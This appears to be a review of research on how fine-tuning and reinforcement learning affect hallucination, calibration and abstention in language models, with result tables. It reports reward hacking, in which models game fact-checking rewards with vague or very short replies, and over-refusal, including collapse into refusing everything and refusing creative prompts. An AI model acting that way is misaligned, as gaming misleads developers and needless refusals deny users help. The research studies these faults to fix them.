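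Another early objection came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as finding that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration, even when accuracy improves.

That finding doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised training before it. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to doing so by testing three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses preferences as RLHF does, but it isn't RL in the usual sense because the model trains on existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers and doesn't write new ones. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

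Their explanation is that pretraining and SFT both reward a model for giving each answer its true probability, while preference training does not. Most RL should be like preference training in this respect. A model trained by RL to answer every question would always give its top answer for the railway station's opening year, 1887. It would make fewer errors than a model that samples its answers, but measuring its confidence by sampling would show 100% confidence and 50% accuracy.

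Worse calibration after RL does not by itself mean more false statements, but it does mean that the spread of a model's answers no longer shows which ones are guesses. Some of the miscalibration may also come from something other than rewards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* mentions evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

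Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observed that the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning often leads a model to make more false claims, and they found causes in both steps.

### Training on mathematics can remove abstention

Most RL for reasoning models now uses problems with checkable answers, and this training can stop a model from admitting ignorance on quite different subjects. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer scored 1 and everything else scored 0, including "I don't know", even though the prompts told the models to write that if they didn't know.

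After training, the models refused unanswerable questions much less often, with refusal rates falling by more than 80% in some cases. Two of the four then refused only 1% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The other two refused 9% and 16%.

The models lost the habit of abstaining even though no demonstrator was involved and they hadn't copied any facts they didn't know. A reward that never favors abstention can therefore teach a model to guess, just as copying a better-informed demonstrator can.

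As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced only 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. They gave the models a point for refusing these. The refusal rate on the unanswerable factual questions rose to between 70% and 99% in three of the models, but only to 35% in the smallest. Accuracy on solvable math problems mostly fell by a few percentage points, though it fell more on a contest set of only 40 problems.

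The remedy's effect on ordinary factual questions is less clear. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also have refused many factual questions it could answer. A model can also learn to spot defective questions without learning anything about the limits of its own knowledge.

### Scoring abstention separately from error

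In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Schulman's proposal more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The training reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they repeated the training with a right-or-wrong reward, which gave −1 for abstaining too.

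These are Llama's average results when it had no documents to consult:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

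The two RL versions at the bottom differ only in the score for abstaining, yet one gave three times as many wrong answers as the other. Compared with the untrained model, the three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers by 33 points and its right answers by only one. Llama must have been able to distinguish doubtful answers to some degree, because abstaining at random would have reduced right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%, while its right answers fell from 23% to 19%.

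After SFT on correct answers, the model stopped abstaining and made many more errors, as Schulman predicted. Some of the additional errors probably had a different cause, though. The same training cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 83% to 16%, which suggests that learning to give answers alone had stopped it from reasoning first.

The RLHF results fit Schulman's doubts about rewards based on preferences. For both Llama and Qwen, RLHF reduced errors on CRAG but increased them on the other three datasets.

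Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining on CRAG, this time letting Llama consult documents. With scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering should be worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. Raising the score made the model more cautious, as expected. Abstentions rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and errors fell from 27% to 19% to 16%.

They also tried identifying the questions the model couldn't answer before training began. They sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if every answer was wrong. Rewarding abstention on the marked questions helped when the reward was otherwise right-or-wrong, but not when it was already three-way. They attribute this to the fixed list going out of date as the model learns to recall more. This supports one of Schulman's main reasons for preferring RL, which is that nobody has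 to work out in advance what the model knows.

### Rewarding accuracy in long answers

Schulman thought long answers would be harder, because they mix true statements with false ones. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared several rewards on requests from real chatbot conversations. One reward was another model's rating of the answer's general quality, and a second was the share of the answer's claims that web documents supported. Their own, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, was 1 if a checking model found nothing in the answer that contradicted the documents, and 0 otherwise.

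The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and the short ones came from two sets of difficult factual questions, which the model could decline to answer.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| SFT on the model's most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% |
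| DPO favoring accurate answers | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| RL for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| RL for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| RL for no contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% |

The general quality reward made long answers less accurate. The model that rated quality put little weight on correctness, a weakness Schulman had complained about in OpenAI's reward model. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

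Rewarding the share of supported claims worked much better, but the model could raise its reward with vague statements that were hard to get wrong, or with true remarks that had little to do with the request. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The version trained to avoid contradictions scored 53.9.

Qwen mostly cut the claims it was likely to get wrong. It didn't refuse long requests altogether, which a model could in theory learn to do when a single error fails the whole answer. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, one of the short question sets, it abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%. When Chen's team told it to guess anyway, it did as well as before training, so the training hadn't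 erased the answers.

This success depended on more than the reward. A reply of "I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it scored 1, the same as a right answer. The reward alone would therefore favor never answering. A KL penalty kept the model from doing this, as did a rule to stop training if performance on any general test fell by more than 10%. In a run with a weaker KL penalty, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative replies. Tripling the penalty prevented this. Leo Gao had worried that a KL penalty would preserve a model's overconfidence, but here it helped keep the model answering questions.

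The reward also doesn't penalize a false claim if the retrieved documents don't mention its subject. This is most likely for obscure facts, where models guess most. The researchers left out requests with fewer than three relevant web pages, so training included few such cases.

### How much should abstaining be worth?

A fixed score for abstaining can suit one model and ruin another. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Right and wrong answers scored 1 and −1, and the team varied the score for "I don't know":

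| Score for abstaining | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen3 4B: right | Qwen3 4B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% | 7% | 60% | 7% |
| 0 | 15% | 78% | 56% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 48% | 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's collapse is far too large to be chance. The theory of collapse into refusal explains it well. Before training, Granite got 46.8% right when it had to answer every question, for an average score of −0.06. Refusing everything beats answering everything once abstaining scores more than that, and Granite's abstentions jumped between the abstention scores of −0.25 and 0. Qwen got 67.5% right, for an average of 0.35, so answering everything was slightly better than refusing everything even when abstaining scored 0.3.

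On open-ended mathematics, by contrast, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before RL. RL therefore had no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained, though its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%.

Jha's team then tried Goldberg's suggestion of having the model copy some abstentions before RL. They replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". After RL, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Plain RL had produced 66% right and 34% wrong, so right answers fell by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by only 8. The two runs used different scores for abstaining, so copying may not be the only cause of the difference.

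Matching the copied abstentions to the questions that Granite got wrong did even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. The researchers attribute this to the number of abstentions, which made up about 60% of that training set. Goldberg expected RL to correct imprecisely placed abstentions, but this training set seems to have had too many.

With KARL, Gao and colleagues tried to avoid such problems by changing the score for abstaining from question to question. The model attempts each question several times. Wrong answers always score −1, while abstaining scores −1 if any attempt is right and 1 if every attempt fails. This process updates the estimate of what the model knows throughout training.

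This reward also encourages more guessing. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, with a 20% chance of being right each time. At least one attempt will probably succeed, and if one does, abstaining loses a point. Answering and abstaining then have about the same expected score, whereas under the ordinary three-way reward the scores are equal when the chance of being right is 50%.

The results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, show the same trade-off. The last two columns give the average score per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses one point or three:

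| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| RL, three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL is the better choice when errors do modest harm, and the ordinary three-way reward is better when they do serious harm. All three kinds of RL do better than no training under either penalty.

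The three-way reward was less reliable with Qwen 2.5 7B. In this experiment, Qwen abstained on 83% of Natural Questions, and its right answers fell from 23% to 12%. When Wei's team trained the same model with the same reward on CRAG, its right answers on Natural Questions fell only from 28% to 24%. The result evidently depends a lot on the choice of training questions, as it did in the theory of collapse.

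*TIAR*, which also adjusts the incentive to abstain for each question, brought smaller gains. It beat the ordinary three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, and each result came from a single training run. A weaker version of the adjustment made both accuracy and abstention collapse, even though the settings on either side of it worked. This suggests that chance had a large effect on these runs.

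### A reward model for doubt

*Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, a blog post by the pseudonymous developer kalomaze, suggests that rewards learned from comparisons can teach a model to admit ignorance, despite the failures of RLHF. In the post's experiment, comparisons taught a reward model to prefer confident answers about well-known researchers and answers that expressed doubt about invented ones. The reward model was a single added layer that took the activations of Qwen3-8B as input, while Qwen3-8B's own weights stayed fixed. It separated the preferred answers from the others in both groups, which is further evidence that the model's activations contain a usable signal.

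In an early run, the training set had unequal numbers of real and invented people, and the reward had no upper limit. The model became more likely to deny knowing real people. Researchers fixed this by balancing the two groups and rewarding the model for matching the usual scores of preferred answers instead of exceeding them. After about 300 training steps, the model had learned to question whether invented researchers existed while still answering questions about real ones.

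The comparisons in this experiment targeted knowledge, whereas InstructGPT's contractors compared answers for overall helpfulness. But the real people were famous enough that Qwen's training data surely covered them. The experiment left out the hard cases, such as real but obscure people about whom the model has learned some facts but not others.

### Deployed models

Results for commercial models are weak and conflicting evidence about the effect of RL on hallucination. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini because it abstained far more often, which looks like the effect of a reward that penalizes errors. Shi and colleagues cite other OpenAI results in which reasoning models, which developers train heavily with RL, hallucinated more than models without such training. Neither comparison holds the rest of the training fixed, so neither can isolate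 the effect of RL.

Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers measure a model's reliability better, but their scores still combine how much the model knows with how often it abstains when it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and the rest wrong scores 60, while one that gets 50 right and abstains on the rest scores only 50, although it never states a falsehood. When the benchmark that Che's team cites was launched, most leading models scored zero or less, so they would have done at least as well by refusing every question. Their scores don't show how much RL contributed to that result.

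Model size affects abstention and factual accuracy differently. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with *TIAR* was better than commercial models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 at abstaining on questions with no known answer, but much less accurate on questions about recent facts. A large model can therefore make fewer errors than a small one because it has learned more facts, even if it is worse at abstaining when it lacks the answer.

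Search complicates the comparison further. When Wei and colleagues gave documents to the Llama model trained with the three-way reward, its right answers rose from 31% to 44%, a larger gain than RL with any reward had produced without documents. A company that adds search and changes its RL in the same release can't tell from the final figures which change helped. To measure the effect of RL, it would have to test the same model before and after RL, without search, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

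## Is reinforcement learning necessary, or can better demonstrations do the same?

Goldberg's claim that truthful answering requires RL depends on the premise that "we don't know what the model knows", which would mean a developer can't keep facts the model doesn't know out of the demonstrations. But a developer can find out much of what the model knows by questioning it before training, and then write demonstrations that give the answers the model knows and say "I don't know" to the other questions.

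Schulman's own account implies that demonstrations matched to what the model knows would work. The Decoder reports that he thought behavior cloning should ideally be based on the network's own knowledge. Labelers usually can't see this knowledge, but that is a practical obstacle that questioning the model might remove.

### What fitted demonstrations would teach

RL is supposed to find by trial and error which questions are worth answering under a given penalty for errors. A developer who has measured the model's accuracy on each training question can instead write demonstrations that answer only those questions. With a penalty of 3, for example, the demonstration for the railway station question would be "I don't know".

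A model that always answers no longer fits such a training set, because it gives a low probability to every demonstrated abstention. Whether the demonstrator answers now depends on the model's own accuracy, which the model can partly predict, and no longer on information hidden from the model. Fitted demonstrations therefore rely on the internal signal in claim 4 as much as RL does.

Measuring accuracy takes many samples. Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each question and counts the question as known only if the model answers it correctly all ten times. A question the model gets right 95% of the time will pass this test only 60% of the time, so many demonstrations will teach the model to withhold good answers.

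### Earlier attempts

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *R-Tuning*, within months of Schulman's lecture. They asked each model every training question once, then trained it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The model still copied facts it lacked, but with an expression of doubt. Its confidence then usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than after ordinary fine-tuning. A variant sorted the questions without an answer key, by asking each one ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This generally worked better still.

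Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built model-specific "I don't know" datasets. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Llama 2 7B Chat. If all ten were right, the training target was one of the model's own answers; otherwise it was a fixed refusal. They also trained the model with preference optimization (DPO) and with PPO, a standard RL algorithm whose reward model was trained on the same labels. All the methods therefore relied on the same source of information about what the model knew.

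| Method | Right answers (trivia) | Proper refusals (trivia) | Total (trivia) | Total (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| RL (PPO) | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |

RL did slightly better than SFT on trivia and somewhat worse on Natural Questions, which none of the models had trained on. The SFT model refused more often than the RL model, so the better method depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The totals favor caution, because they count a refusal as proper even if the model would have been right nine times out of ten. The RL model was also first trained with SFT on half of the data, so this was not a test of RL alone.

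Refusal training worked better when the labels were fitted to the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama on refusals fitted to other models, its trivia total fell from 74.8% with its own labels to 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan 2's. Llama wrongly refused 36% of all questions with Baichuan 2's labels, compared with 19% with its own. The Mistral and Baichuan 2 datasets also contained more refusals, which explains part of the difference.

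In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used the model's own answers as demonstrations. In a preliminary test, Llama 2 7B wrote biographies with and without retrieved documents. Evidence supported 55% of the claims written with documents and 39% of those written without. Yet training on the more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model (35.7%) than training on the unaided ones (37.9%). The gap was much larger with direct preference optimization (DPO). Training the model to prefer the document-based biographies to its unaided ones lowered its score to 23.5%, while training it to prefer the most accurate of its unaided ones raised the score to 41.6%. The source of the preferred answers, whether the model's stored knowledge or retrieved documents, mattered more than their accuracy.

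The full FLAME method therefore fine-tunes on the pretrained model's own answers to prompts that call for facts and on human answers to the rest, then applies DPO that includes a score for factual accuracy. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the share of biography claims that were supported by 5.6 points compared with the usual SFT and DPO, with no loss in instruction following.

Meta included a related step, called knowledge probing, in training Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers sampled the model's answers to factual questions and generated refusals for the questions it consistently got wrong. The aim was for the model to "know what it knows".

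### How Recall Rewrite works

A refusal is a crude target for a long answer in which the model knows most of the facts. Kang and colleagues pointed out that SFT would need custom answers that leave out the unfamiliar parts and keep the rest, which are hard to collect. They saw this as a reason to use RL, which needs only a score. Recall Rewrite, the method that Becker and colleagues developed, produces such answers automatically:

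1. A helper model, GPT-5 mini, splits each human-written answer into claims. It separates claims that require knowledge from those that rest on opinion, context or general reasoning, which always stay.
2. The helper sorts the knowledge claims into known and unknown by questioning the base model and judging its ten answers about each claim. This is the same test that the team used to vary the share of known claims.
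3. The helper rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

Ordinary SFT on the rewritten answers follows. For Qwen 3 4B, the method turned 302 of 3,467 answers into refusals.

One human answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen gave 27%, dark matter's share of all mass and energy, in all ten of its answers, so the helper deleted the sentence. The deleted claim was true, but copying it would have taught Qwen to state a figure it didn't have.

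The method also makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, although Qwen gave the right year in nine of ten answers. The questions also asked for the city, and three of the answers named the wrong one, which was one more contradiction than the test allows.

### What the rewritten answers gained and lost

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with other ways of preparing the same data. They asked each model for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 varied subjects, then checked the claims against Wikipedia or web pages.

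| Training answers for Qwen 3 4B | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Supported share, biographies | Supported share, varied subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME (SFT stage only) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

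FLAME's first stage alone did not help, probably because a base model's answers include its own errors. Evidence Rewrite also starts from a base model's answer but removes claims that Wikipedia does not support. UNITcut starts from the human answer and removes claims that the base model gives a low probability.

Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable biographies, but it halved the number of supported claims. The figures imply that unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to 2,000. Most of its refusals were sensible. The model trained on human answers attempted 248 of the 252 biographies that the Recall Rewrite model refused, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. When both models wrote a biography, Recall Rewrite cut the average number of false claims from 15.6 to 8.0 and of true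 claims from 14.7 to 10.3.

Much of the gain on biographies came from the demonstrated refusals. When the researchers kept only 100 of these refusals in the training set, the model refused 66 biographies and its supported share was 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's. On the varied subjects, the share hardly changed. Removing unknown claims evidently made answers more accurate, but the model needed example refusals to learn to turn down whole questions about obscure people.

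The model also refused more questions that it should have answered. Becker and colleagues used three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable because they contained a false premise or an invented concept. Their precision and recall figures imply these refusal rates:

| Unanswerable questions contain | Unanswerable, human answers | Unanswerable, Recall Rewrite | Answerable, human answers | Answerable, Recall Rewrite |
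|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented words | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with a noun replaced | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Refusals of answerable questions roughly doubled in every set. This increase overstates the harm, because "answerable" means that an answer exists, and a 4-billion-parameter model will not know every answer. "I don't know" may be the right reply when the model doesn't know the answer.

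Other refusals were plainly mistakes. On a test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing, which need no stored facts. These mistakes seem to come from the helper model, which had replaced some human answers to creative prompts with refusals. The helper model also refused to say whether someone who had eaten no food that day had eaten pizza, although it had found no unknown claim in the human answer. In 114 of its 302 refusals, it had removed at most a quarter of the knowledge claims. A rule against refusing when most of an answer remains would probably help.

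The loss of supported claims may be avoidable too. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 4B refused 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but still made 6,100 supported claims, and 60.5% of its claims were supported. It was trained on different data and in more stages, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

### The comparison with RL on OLMo 3

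For OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the developers have published versions from each stage of training. Becker and colleagues tested these against two models that they trained themselves from the same base:

| OLMo 3 7B | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Supported share, biographies | Supported share, varied subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
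| Official, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Official, after RL | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| SFT on human answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| SFT on Recall Rewrite answers | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

SFT on rewritten answers came within five points of the official RL model on biographies and beat it by four points on the varied subjects. This is evidence against the claim that only RL can make a model more truthful, but it doesn't show that rewriting works as well as RL.

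The official model had different training data, and its RL followed both SFT and DPO. Of its 21-point gain on biographies, 15 points came with DPO and 6 with RL. It also refused nearly twice as many biographies as the rewritten-data model, and leaving out hard cases raises the share of claims that are supported. It still made about 1,100 more supported claims than that model. The RL rewarded answers that could be verified automatically, so the comparison doesn't show what a reward designed to penalize false statements would have done. A fair test would start from one base model, use the same prompts for both methods and compare them at the same refusal rate.

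### How much of the dispute is about words?

Under Goldberg's broad definition, Recall Rewrite is a kind of RL because the helper model scores the base model's answers, so its success doesn't count against the claim that RL is required. But Goldberg also describes RL as training a model to give answers that score well. In Recall Rewrite, the scores only determine which claims stay in a text that the model then learns to copy, so by that description the method is behavior cloning.

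The mathematics also makes the boundary hard to draw. When RL gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its basic update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the weights. Wrong answers drop out, and what remains is the SFT update on the model's own right answers. Cheng's team used such answers as targets for known questions, so on those questions their SFT begins in nearly the same direction as RL. The two methods diverge as training goes on, because RL keeps drawing new answers from the changed model, while SFT keeps using the old ones. If a developer questioned the model again after each round and rewrote the demonstrations, even that difference would mostly disappear.

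Some results count against Goldberg's claim even under the broad definition. UNITcut uses the model's own probabilities, with no outside score, to choose which claims to keep. It raised the supported share of biography claims by nine points, but it did not teach the model to abstain.

Goldberg is right that demonstrators who know nothing about the model can't reliably fit their answers to it. Both RL and rewriting the demonstrations supply the missing information, RL by scoring the model's samples and rewriting by probing the model beforehand. RL has the advantage that its information stays current, whereas a fixed list of questions the model can't answer correctly can go out of date during training, as apparently happened to Wei's team.

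### Costs

Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in helper-model fees for 3,468 prompts, which would come to about $13,000 for a million. The base model also had to write about 400,000 short answers for this small dataset. A developer could reuse the claims and questions for another model, but would have to repeat the answering, judging and rewriting. Becker and colleagues consider the process too expensive for large training sets without a cheaper way to probe the model.

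RL has to score new answers throughout training, which is slow when each long answer needs fact-checking. Kang and colleagues found their fact-checker too slow to use directly as a reward, so they trained a reward model to predict its scores. The reward model also had to suit the language model being trained. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers greatly overrated what Llama 2 7B wrote about unfamiliar subjects. One trained on Llama's own answers did not. Llama's answers were mostly wrong on subjects it didn't know, so this reward model learned to give low scores there. RL with the second reward model produced about as many true facts as RL with the first, and far fewer false ones.

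The two methods also have different risks. Recall Rewrite deletes some facts that the model could have recalled, and a careless rewriter can teach the model to refuse harmless requests. A model trained with RL can collapse into refusing everything or learn to exploit faults in the reward, and RL can reinforce abstention only if the model already abstains sometimes. Fitted demonstrations could teach it to do so, so a developer might benefit from using both methods, but Becker's team did not test whether RL adds to the gains from rewriting.
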